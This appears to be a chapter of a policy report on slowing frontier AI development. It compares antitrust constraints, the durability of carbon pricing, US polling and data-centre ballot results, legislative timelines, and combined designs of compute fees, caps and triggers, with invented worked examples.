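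*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that safety rules slow companies enough to make them lose a race, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make the competing countries more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries have mostly avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of people without an explicit agreement, although both might make them more competitive. However, those technologies attract widespread moral disgust, which AI doesn't, and no country has feared that forgoing cloning would cause it to lose a war.

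Some policies are easier to reverse than others if China gets too close. Under a cap on research compute, American companies keep their chips and can return to full speed quickly. A ban on new data centres would take much longer to undo. The AI Futures Project recommends speeding up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. It expects a slowdown by the US alone to gain at most a year or so, but thinks an international agreement could gain years, or even decades.

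### Antitrust law

American companies can't simply agree to slow down, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. According to Gan, Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting.

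An agreement on safety tests fits that category fairly well. An agreement to train smaller models or release them later looks more like a limit on output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Slowing AI, unlike delaying pollution controls, might protect the public, but companies would have to persuade a court of that. Gan notes that even the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed, may raise antitrust concerns because it commits its signatories to regular meetings on standards.

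Companies could argue that a cap on research moves compute to their customers, who could use current models more while they wait for better ones. Gan warns that this doesn't prove customers would be better off, because the better models would arrive later. A government could remove most of the legal risk by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law don't need to agree with each other. Congress could also exempt agreements on the pace of research while still banning agreements on prices.

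## Political backlash and durability

A legal limit spares companies the antitrust problem, but a later government can lift it. Carbon pricing is the best guide to how that happens, because several governments raised a carbon price on a published schedule and then had to defend it to voters.

### Which carbon prices lasted

| Place | Price per tonne of carbon dioxide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France, fuel tax | €7 in 2014, €44.60 in 2018, due to reach €86 in 2022 | Government cancelled the 2019 rise; rate still €44.60 in 2025 |
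| Australia | A$23 in 2012, A$24.15 in 2013 | Parliament repealed it in July 2014 |
| Canada, fuel charge | C$20 in 2019, C$80 in 2024, due to reach C$170 in 2030 | Government cut it to zero on 1 April 2025 |
| British Columbia, consumer tax | C$10 in 2008, C$80 in 2024 | Province ended it on 1 April 2025 |
| European Union, permits | Market price, averaging €73 at auction in 2025 | In force since 2005 |
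| Washington State, permits | Market price, $48.50 at the first auction in 2023 | Voters rejected repeal in November 2024, 62% to 38% |

France's fuel tax rose every year with little protest while oil was cheap. Oil prices also rose in 2018, and by autumn diesel cost about 23% more than a year earlier. The next tax increase, due in January 2019, would have added about 6.5 cents a litre. On 17 November 2018, about 280,000 people wearing yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. The government cancelled the increase within three weeks and soon announced about €10 billion of other concessions.

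Australia's carbon price applied to about 350 large emitters and exempted petrol for private cars. The government also gave households tax cuts and higher benefits, worth slightly more on average than the expected rise in their living costs. But electricity bills were already climbing because of spending on power lines, and Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to "axe the tax", and his government repealed it two years after it began.

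Canada's fuel charge lasted six years. The federal government returned about 90% of the revenue to households, most of which got back more than they paid directly. In October 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau exempted home heating oil, which is common in the Atlantic provinces, for three years. Provinces that heat with natural gas then demanded the same treatment. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, ordered the charge cut to zero on his first day in office, so it ended without an election win by the Conservatives, who had campaigned against it for years.

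British Columbia's carbon tax used to be the standard example of a durable one. A centre-right government introduced it and used the revenue to cut other taxes. It survived the 2009 election, when the opposition campaigned against it, and a change of governing party in 2017. It ended after nearly 17 years, on the same day as the federal charge, because the premier had promised to drop it once federal law no longer required a carbon tax.

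Canada and British Columbia kept their carbon prices for large industrial emitters. The EU's permit market also mostly covers power stations, factories and airlines, and it survived a surplus that once pushed its price below €4. But governments postponed the opening of a second EU market, for heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028. Carbon prices seem to last longer when people don't see them at the pump, although there are exceptions. Sweden has taxed the carbon in motor fuel since 1991, and Australia repealed a price on industry.

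### Why rebates didn't protect the taxes

Economists had long recommended returning the revenue to households, on the theory that people would support a tax that left them better off. Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, tested this on about 3,000 French people a few months after the protests began. They described a further increase of €50 a tonne, with the money divided equally among all adults. By their calculations about 70% of people would gain, but only 14% expected to, and only about 10% approved of the plan.

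Most respondents also thought, wrongly, that the policy would hurt the poor more than the rich, and doubted that it would reduce pollution. People who came to believe that they wouldn't lose money were much more likely to accept the tax. But telling respondents that they wouldn't lose money changed few minds, because opponents tended to disregard good news about the policy. This response is consistent with distrust of the government, though Douenne and Fabre note that uncertainty or motivated reasoning could also explain it.

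Those respondents were judging a hypothetical rebate, but Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied real ones in Canada and Switzerland in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*. They surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of the fuel charge. In both countries, many people didn't know about the rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. Telling some respondents how much they personally received had no effect on support for carbon pricing in Switzerland and may have reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters.

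Part of the problem was probably how the rebates were presented. Switzerland pays its rebate as a discount on health insurance premiums. Canada first paid its rebate as a tax credit, then as a bank deposit that some banks labelled obscurely. Drivers, however, saw the price of petrol every time they filled up. An AI dividend would have the same problem in a milder form, because most people wouldn't see the tax either.

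### A new fight every year

Scheduled increases help companies plan, but they also give opponents a date to organise protests around. Canada's carbon charge went up every 1 April. The 2024 increase added only about 3 cents to a litre of petrol, but seven of the ten provincial premiers opposed it. France had the same problem with its carbon tax, which rose every January.

A compute fee meant to cut growth from fourfold to twofold a year would need much bigger steps than these, with rates of about 100%, 300% and 700% in its first three years. Developers could campaign against a larger tax increase each year.

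A cap that doubles every year has the same effect on compute as a tax that rises every year, but each annual change loosens the limit. Each January the government would announce that developers could train models twice as large as before. Opponents would have to argue that the limit should rise faster, which is a weaker slogan than "axe the tax". The cap's burden would still grow every year, but no single date would make that visible. A cap on the share of compute used for research needs no annual change, so opponents would have no regular date to organise around.

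### Starting weak and building support

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* that, despite the risk of backlash, an early policy can make a stricter one possible later. It can do this by lowering the cost of complying, creating companies and workers who benefit from the policy, and building the agencies needed to run a stronger one. Their main examples are Germany and California. German subsidies helped make solar panels cheaper, and California spent years on efficiency standards and renewable energy before it opened its carbon market in 2013. The state has since extended that market to 2045.

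Washington State's history fits the theory. Voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. The legislature then passed a permit market, which began in 2023 and had raised more than $2 billion by the time voters could repeal it. Public transport agencies, tribes and local governments were already receiving money from it, and the campaign to keep the market heavily outspent its opponents. British Columbia's tax cuts created no comparable group of supporters, since nobody loses a job when a small income-tax cut ends.

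The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest case for scheduled tightening. It limited chemicals, mainly CFCs, that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. In 1990 they replaced the final step with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and money from a common fund. Every country eventually joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

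Several features of the Montreal Protocol made it easier to tighten. Expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the available substitutes. A two-thirds majority could speed up the schedule for chemicals already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

The industry's position mattered as much as the design of the Montreal Protocol. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no substitute to sell if research slows. Phasing out CFCs gets easier with time as users switch, but a limit on AI gets harder to hold because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

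An AI policy could still build supporters in stages. Like Larsen and Dean's disclosure-first plan, audited compute accounts would create a profession of auditors and a body of data before anyone had to slow down. A cap on research would give customers more computing power. But the companies most likely to support a strict rule are those it helps against their rivals, so the support that makes the rule durable can also make it look like a favour to them.

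### Who would protest

A fee on research compute would fall on a few companies rather than on millions of drivers. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that when a few pay for a policy that benefits many, those who pay have a strong reason to organise, while most of those who benefit hardly notice. Such a law often needs a scandal or a disaster to pass. Afterwards, public attention fades while the companies keep lobbying the agency that enforces the law. The main risk to a compute fee is therefore that exemptions and delays will slowly weaken it.

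Australia's experience shows how a charge on a few companies can become a household issue, since opponents could point to electricity bills. A fee on research compute would not directly raise the cost of answering a customer's question, so opponents would probably complain instead about delayed benefits, such as medicines that the next model might have helped to find. If developers raised subscription prices to recover the fee, opponents could attack those increases too.

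Companies would have plenty of money for such a campaign, but the spending may achieve little. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a network linked to the super PAC Leading the Future spent millions on 2026 midterm races from South Carolina to Arizona, with little success. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

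### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans' views on the speed of AI barely changed during 2026. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was moving too quickly in a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

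Support for slowing down is also broad. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Nearly a third were unsure or didn't answer, and a campaign could move them either way. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) adds that 73% of respondents put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping the US lead, while 23% put the lead first. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

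Answers about stopping depend much more on the wording. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published a survey of 2,000 adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support both, and they had first read descriptions of advanced AI and arguments about its benefits and risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many people probably see "until safety is proven" as a reasonable condition, although on some experts' views the pause would last decades.

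The Bryson Gillette survey also suggests that opponents of a pause could campaign on the cures it might delay. Curing diseases persuaded more respondents than any other benefit or risk listed, with 83% calling it a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. The most persuasive risk, that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways, was a good reason not to develop it for 64%. The survey asked about each reason separately, so it doesn't show how many people would still support a pause that delayed a cure.

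Evidence on taxes is thinner. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gave 1,000 people a list of ideas in June and asked them to "check all" that they would want policymakers to adopt:

| Idea | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres and pay all Americans a dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
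| Remove tax breaks for data centres | 35.9% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The tax came first, but its lead over the next three ideas is too small to mean much given the 3.1-point margin of error. The question also paired the tax with a dividend, the combination that French respondents didn't trust in practice. The ban would cover use by everyone, so its low score is weak evidence about support for a moratorium on training.

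Distrust of politicians may matter more than any of these figures, because people can want the government to act and still doubt how it would use the power. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulation.

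A gap between the parties also makes repeal more likely when power changes hands. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), conducted in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The gap is wide, but majorities of both parties agree. Canada's Conservatives, by contrast, made opposition to the carbon charge part of their identity. Pacing is less partisan so far, although it could become more so if Congress passes it on a party-line vote.

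### Data centres on the ballot

The November 2026 elections tested public opinion on data centres through votes rather than polls. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data-centre construction. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that voters chose restriction in 40 of them. Some measures were outright bans and others moratoria. Ruddock counts thirteen states with such votes.

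In Ohio, several towns passed restrictions on data centres with more than 70% of the vote. Ruddock describes ten cities and villages that amended their charters with the support of Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign against very large data centres. These changes may last, since undoing a charter amendment generally takes another public vote. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses on construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet.

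These votes are weaker evidence about frontier AI than the headlines suggest. Voters were worried about electricity costs and local control (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). A town that bans a data centre doesn't limit what a developer trains elsewhere. Most of the places that voted also already had organised opposition. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two messages more widely. Building data centres while protecting consumers and making tech companies pay their share scored a net +44, while slowing or stopping construction scored only +4.

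Still, the local results show that a moratorium can win a public vote when people can see the project and the cost of stopping it falls on somebody else. The situation was roughly the reverse with a carbon tax, where people could see the cost but not the benefit.

### The reception of Amodei's proposals

Amodei's essays drew criticism from left and right, and much of it focused on who was proposing the rules. The usual charge is regulatory capture, meaning an industry shaping the rules meant to restrain it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, a piece for the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to claim that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

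The academic Dave Karpf gives the most detailed version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which would have to change little because it already tests and audits its models the way it wants others to. He also doubts that evaluators embedded in companies would be independent, because those who earn far less than the staff beside them will want to be hired, and those the industry pays well will depend on it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose large fines.

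This is a good argument against relying on voluntary access, and Amodei partly meets it in his November outline by asking Congress for binding rules. The charge of self-interest is harder to assess because some rules would restrict the leading company more than others. A requirement to test every model is least burdensome for a company that already does it, while a waiting period or a ceiling on training runs restricts the leader first. Anthropic can have a commercial interest in a rule that would also make AI safer, so its support is only weak evidence for or against the rule.

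Conservatives were unenthusiastic for other reasons. Terry, in National Review, described Amodei as again asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company. Trump has pushed back against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter post *AI*), but a pacing bill passed before 2029 would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

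### Easy to pass, easy to lift

A ban is much easier to explain than a schedule of caps on research compute, and governments can adopt one quickly after a shock. Five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in April 2010, the Obama administration imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A judge blocked the order in June, the administration issued a new one in July, and it lifted the moratorium early, in October. The stricter safety rules it wrote during those months stayed in place. A short ban can therefore lead to durable rules if officials use the time to write them.

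Gradual rules have no special protection against sudden reversal. Canada's consumer carbon charge rose to C$80 a tonne over five years, and the government then cut it to zero with a single order. A government could remove a scheduled cap on training runs just as quickly.

The stricter a rule is, the more it delays development for each month it stays in force. A halt delays development by a full month per month. If training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a cap that doubles yearly delays development by half a month per month. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt has a 40% chance of repeal each year and the cap has a 10% chance. The halt would last two and a half years on average and delay development by the same amount. The cap would last ten years on average and delay development by five. At these growth rates, a halt delays development more than the cap unless it is at least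 twice as likely to be repealed.

Developers catching up after a repeal would undo part of the delay achieved by either a gradual or a threshold-triggered policy. The date of the repeal may matter more than how long such policies last on average, since a rule that ends just before dangerous models arrive has done little good.

### How long a law takes

Readers of the AI Futures Project's August plan raised a more basic objection in their comments. The plan's premise was that the government could require pacing almost at once. One reader estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule:

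- Several committees in each house would have to approve a bill, and a contested one needs 60 votes in the Senate.
- Even after a disaster, big laws take time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting came about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking came 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed.
- An agency then needs money and staff, and usually takes 12 to 24 months to write a rule, publish a draft and answer public comments.
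- Companies can sue, and a judge can freeze the rule while the case continues.

The president may not have the power to slow AI development under existing laws. No statute mentions training runs or compute shares. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, doesn't authorise tariffs, which makes it a shaky basis for limits on AI development. The Defense Production Act is designed to increase production, and using it to restrict data centres would be new.

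At fourfold annual growth, training runs would grow 256-fold in four years, so a rule that took that long would come far too late if the forecasts behind it are right. But the four-year estimate assumes ordinary politics. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, and that the government had already held models back in the summer of 2026 without a new law. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

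The design of the rule also affects how long it takes to come into force. Congress could write a number, such as a ceiling on training runs, directly into the statute, and that limit could take effect before any agency had finished a rulebook. A system based on safety cases needs assessors, standards and an appeals process first. A third reader suggested drafting the bill now so that it is ready when the next incident creates the political will.

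A law passed in a hurry after a disaster is more likely to be badly written, and officials are more likely to use it later for something else. Several readers worried less about delay than about what a government would do with a standing power to slow AI. One feared that security agencies would use it to control what citizens can do with AI. Another, living outside the United States, was equally worried about any government holding the power.

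The worry has precedents. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned about only in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection. The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down also rested on a law written nearly 50 years earlier for other purposes.

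A power to block a particular model is easier to abuse than a published limit that applies to everyone, because an official can use it against one company for reasons that are hard to disprove. But a fixed limit becomes outdated as algorithms improve, so someone must be able to change it. The Montreal Protocol handled this by having expert panels report and a large majority of governments decide.

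Congress could also give the power an expiry date. Section 215 of the Patriot Act had one from the start, but Congress repeatedly renewed the section, which lapsed only in 2020, more than 18 years after it became law. An expiry date limits abuse only if legislators are willing to let the power lapse. It also lets opponents end a slowdown by blocking renewal.

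## Designs that combine fees, caps and triggers

A government can combine a fee with a cap, so that each limits the damage if the other is set at the wrong level. It can also add a trigger that tightens both when evidence of danger appears.

### A cap with a fee above it and a subsidy below it

The standard version comes from pollution control. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a scheme that would work like this for compute:

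1. The government issues permits for a total amount of compute, and developers can trade them.
2. A developer that uses more compute than its permits allow pays a fee, p₂, on each extra unit.
3. A developer that uses less receives a subsidy, p₁, on each unused permit. The subsidy is lower than the fee.

The permit price then stays between the subsidy, p₁, and the fee, p₂, because nobody would sell a permit for less than the subsidy or buy one for more than the fee. If the regulator chooses the numbers well, the scheme can't do worse than a plain fee or a plain cap, because setting p₁ equal to p₂ makes it a fee, and setting p₁ at zero and p₂ so high that nobody would pay it makes it a cap.

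In the earlier example of Weitzman's theorem, the two pure instruments were equally good when C'' = 2, B'' = −2 and the cost shock was +2 or −2. Suppose the expected marginal cost at the target is 10. A fee of 10 makes restraint rise or fall by one unit, while a cap keeps it fixed. The ideal change is half a unit, so each instrument is off by half a unit, with an average loss of 0.5. With p₂ = 11 and p₁ = 9, developers change their restraint by the ideal half unit and there is no loss.

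Real regulators would not get so close, because finding the best p₁, p₂ and number of permits generally requires knowing how firms' actual costs are distributed, as Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) point out in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*. Permit trading may not work either. Christiansen and Smith (2013) note in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* that there may be too few firms to sustain a competitive market, which is probably true of frontier AI.

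Kennedy and colleagues study a simpler substitute, in which every firm faces the same price schedule and the price of each further unit rises with the firm's own total. This lets the price adjust to costs that the regulator can't see, but large and small firms then pay different prices for their last unit, so compute isn't always limited where doing so costs least. In their model, the schedule should be steeper when all firms face the same shocks and flatter when firms visibly differ. For five similar developers with identical shocks, each one's price should rise five times as fast as marginal harm rises with total compute, because growth at one developer signals growth at all five. If the visible differences between developers vary as much as the shared shocks do, the price should rise only two and a half times as fast as marginal harm.

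### Price floors and ceilings in practice

Modern carbon markets use a similar idea, often called a price collar. California and Québec hold joint auctions and refuse to sell permits below a floor price, which is $27.94 a tonne in 2026, according to the Québec environment ministry's *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report* (2026). If prices rise far enough, California sells extra permits from a reserve, first at $65.31 and then at $83.92, according to the California Air Resources Board's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025). At a ceiling price of $102.52, companies can buy as many permits as they need to comply.

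The floor set the price at one of the four auctions in 2026, the one in February. That sale closed at $27.94 with some permits for 2029 unsold, according to E&E News' *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*. CARB reported prices of $28.81 in May and $32.48 in August, and the price in November was $32.88, according to Québec's environment ministry's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). None of these prices reached $39.19, the level at which CARB schedules additional reserve sales, so the upper limits had no direct effect.

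The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a permit market for power stations in north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states, sets a minimum auction price. Permits sold at that minimum in every auction from late 2010 to the end of 2012, but in 2025 it was only $2.62, while permits averaged about $22. To limit high prices, RGGI releases extra permits from a reserve when bids pass a trigger price, but this can't hold the price down once the reserve runs out.

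| RGGI auction | Trigger price | Reserve permits | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | All sold | $4.00 |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | A third of 12.0 million sold | $13.00 |
| March 2026 | $18.22 | All 7.85 million sold | $24.99 |
| June 2026 | $18.22 | None left | $35.00 |
| September 2026 | $18.22 | 1.15 million offered | $37.65 |

The reserve also opened in 2015, 2023 and 2025, among other occasions. The 2014 row comes from JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve (Which Sells Out, Too)*, the 2021 row from ESAI Power's *RGGI Auction 54 Update*, and the September price from Courtin, Goodman and Brindle's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (2026). The reserve held the price at the trigger in 2021, when demand was slightly too high, but in 2026 demand was much too high and the price ended up at twice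 the trigger.

An AI collar would come under more pressure. Suppose permits for compute double every year while demand would otherwise grow fourfold, with a price elasticity of 1. A reserve holding 10% of the cap, like RGGI's in 2021, would cover the growing gap for about seven weeks. Selling unlimited permits at a ceiling price would work for longer, but the ceiling would eventually replace the cap. The price of compute with a permit would double each year relative to the price without one, so developers would reach a ceiling set at four times the permit-free price after two years. The policy would then act like a constant 300% fee, and compute would again grow fourfold a year. To keep the cap binding, the ceiling would have to roughly double every year, whereas RGGI's trigger rises by 7%.

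### Calero's layered design

The most detailed mixture for frontier AI is Calero's, which has four parts:

- **A hard cap on research compute.** Each company may use only a certain total per year, counting failed runs. The cap is for sudden dangers.
- **A convex tax below the cap.** The rate rises as a company approaches the cap and starts high enough to spare small developers. It is for harms that grow more smoothly.
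- **A cap on any single training run.** Without it, a company could put its whole research allowance into one enormous run. It also takes effect sooner, since limits on research mostly slow later models.
- **A larger research allowance for developers with approved safety cases.** Safety work then earns a company more compute, which gives it a commercial reason to do more.

To address unemployment, Calero proposes a separate tax on customers' use of AI that rises with a model's capability. Calero is less sure of this tax because capability is hard to measure and, if the tax got too high, customers could switch to downloadable open models.

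Calero also has doubts about the main design. Research compute is spread over thousands of experiments, which makes it harder to track than one large run. Some uses are hard to classify, such as generating training data or a company's finance department using the company's own models. Calero would count compute as research if the company controls it and the results benefit research in some way. An auditor could check the total by subtracting customers' inference from all the compute a company owns, but a dishonest company could label research as inference.

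A company could also split into several entities, each with its own allowance, so the regulator would need to count related entities as one. Calero notes that developers learn from published research and from each other, so limits on each company might not slow the field much without a field-wide limit.

### Softening a threshold

A government can make a threshold less abrupt with a phase-in band, in which the burden grows over a range of compute instead of starting all at once. In the earlier example of gaming, crossing the threshold cost $1.5 billion and each extra tenth of the threshold's compute was worth $0.3 billion. If the government spreads the $1.5 billion evenly between 1.0 and 1.25 times the threshold, each tenth in the band costs $0.6 billion, twice what it is worth, so every developer that would have stopped at the threshold still does. If the band extends to 2.0 times the threshold,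 each tenth costs $0.15 billion and no developer has a reason to stop at the threshold. But developers would have no reason to train smaller runs either, so the band would raise money and slow them very little.

A policy can also reduce switching caused by measurement error by using different levels for turning a restriction on and off. Suppose a restriction applies whenever AI progress reaches twice its normal pace, the true pace is exactly twice normal, and each quarterly measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2. With a single level, the restriction would switch on or off about twice a year from measurement error alone. If it switches on at 2.0 and off only at 1.5, each measurement has less than a 1% chance of lifting it by mistake. The EU's carbon reserve has a similar gap, since it withholds permits when more than 833 million are in circulation and releases them only when fewer than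 400 million are.

A gap between the levels that start and end a restriction doesn't help if the restriction changes what officials measure. If the restriction halves the pace of progress, the reading falls from 2 to 1, the restriction ends, and progress speeds up again. Lifting the restriction should depend on something else, such as a proven method for monitoring models.

A trigger can also change the slope of a schedule rather than impose a ban. A cap that doubles every year could switch to doubling every two years when a test indicates a dangerous capability. A false alarm that lasts three months would then put the cap six weeks behind schedule, compared with three months under a ban on any increase. Developers would also lose less by reporting bad results, and so have less reason to hide them. If the danger is real, though, the cap would still rise by 9% in the first three months.

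### Who turns the dial

A formula can adjust these parts much faster than an agency can. RGGI's reserve opens during the same auction in which bids pass the trigger price. But after the reserve ran out in March 2026, the formula could release no more allowances. In June, with the price at $35, the states said they would begin considering "targeted measures" on affordability, according to Carbon Pulse's *RGGI Market* (2026). They had agreed in July 2025 on two larger reserves, but Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2025) lists their start as 2027. At the fourfold annual rate, compute for frontier training would grow eightfold in the 18 months between that agreement and the new reserves.

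Calero describes two ways to avoid such delays. The first is automatic circuit-breakers, which would tighten the rules as soon as a measurement crossed a set level. For an intelligence explosion, the measurements could include how much AI raises researchers' productivity, the share of compute that a company uses for its own research, and how fast test scores are rising. The second is for the government to forecast progress and set a path for the rules in advance, which would apply unless officials overrode it.

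A formula can't respond faster than its data arrives. Developers could report compute every two weeks, but METR needed about eleven weeks of access to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A formula also can't easily take account of a rival country. The AI Futures Project would relax its limit on risk if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules, and both decisions need human judgement. A workable compromise might be a formula that applies by default but that an agency can override briefly and within limits. The agency would then have less power to favour a company than if it set the limits itself, and mistakes in the formula could be corrected without waiting for a new law.

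### One developer under four rules

The numbers and rules in this example are invented. One unit of compute is the size of an assumed threshold for training runs. A developer plans a run of 1.2 units, a tenth of its 12 units of research compute for the year. Each tenth of a unit in the run is worth $300 million more than it costs, and each month of delay costs the developer $150 million. The twelfth unit of research compute is worth just what it costs, and each unit the developer gives up makes the last remaining one worth $500 million more.

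A notch charges a $1.5 billion fee for any run above one unit. The developer would gain only $0.6 billion by going from 1.0 to 1.2 units, so it stops at 1.0.

**Convex fee.** The fee is $2.5 billion times the square of the number of units by which the run exceeds half a unit. At 1.1 units, another tenth of a unit would cost slightly more than it is worth, so the developer stops there. It pays a fee of $0.9 billion and loses $0.3 billion of value.

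If the cap is one unit today and doubles every year, a 1.2-unit run becomes legal in a little over three months. Waiting would cost the developer $0.47 billion and training a smaller run now would cost $0.6 billion, so it waits. If a month's delay cost more than about $190 million, it would train a one-unit run immediately.

In a layered design, research compute is untaxed up to six units. The tax on each further unit then rises steadily from zero to $2 billion at ten units, the hard cap. An approved safety case raises that cap to 12 units, and no single run may exceed 1.5. The developer cuts its research compute to nine units, where the tax on the last unit equals its value of $1.5 billion. It keeps its run at 1.2 units because the run is worth more than the tax, and takes the whole cut from its experiments. It pays $2.25 billion in tax and gives up research worth another $2.25 billion.

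The last column shows a second developer that plans a run of 3.2 units and places the same value on each tenth.

| Rule | Run planned at 1.2 | Cost to that developer | Run planned at 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notch | 1.0 | $0.6bn | 3.2 |
| Convex fee | 1.1 | $1.2bn | 1.1 |
| Cap doubling yearly | 1.2, three months late | $0.5bn | 3.2, 20 months late |
| Layered design | 1.2, with 28% less for experiments | $4.5bn | 1.5 |

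The notch shrinks the smaller run most and doesn't affect the larger one. The layered design doesn't affect the smaller run but slows the progress that follows it. If progress depends on research compute as in Tadepalli's formula, cutting that compute by a quarter slows progress by about 12%.

The safety-case allowance does not help the first developer yet, because the tax keeps it to nine units and the cap is ten. The cap would start to limit the developer once its plans reached 14 units, which would take about six weeks at fourfold annual growth. Unless the tax schedule rose along with the cap, the design would therefore soon become a plain cap for every frontier developer.

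### When the layered design does worse

A layered design with four parts takes longer to put into law than a simple cap. Suppose Congress could pass a cap on single runs that took effect in six months. The layered design would take two years, because it needs audited accounts, a tax office that understands them and assessors for safety cases. Suppose also that the simple cap delays development by half a month for every month in force, and the layered design by three-quarters of a month. The simple cap would build up nine months of delay before the layered design began, and the layered design would catch up only five years from now. If better algorithms reduced the simple cap's delay to 0.29 months per month, the layered design would catch up in about three years. If dangerous models arrived before the layered design caught up, the simple cap would have done more good.

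Weak auditing is a bigger problem. If the developer in the worked case can pass off three units of research as customer service, its best choice is to report 7.5 units and use 10.5. This reduces its tax by three-quarters and halves the real cut in research. An honest rival would still cut to nine, so the design would favour the company most willing to cheat. If the developer split into two companies with six units each, and the regulator didn't add them together, it would pay no tax and keep all 12 units. Because its run is below the 1.5 limit, no part of the layered design would slow it, whereas the simple cap would still make it wait three months.

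A legislature could start with the limit on single runs and add the research layers once auditors had tested the accounts. Calero recognizes the political case for a weak early version that the government tightens as evidence requires, but also takes seriously the opposing argument that a government with the authority to slow AI will use it even when another tool would work better.
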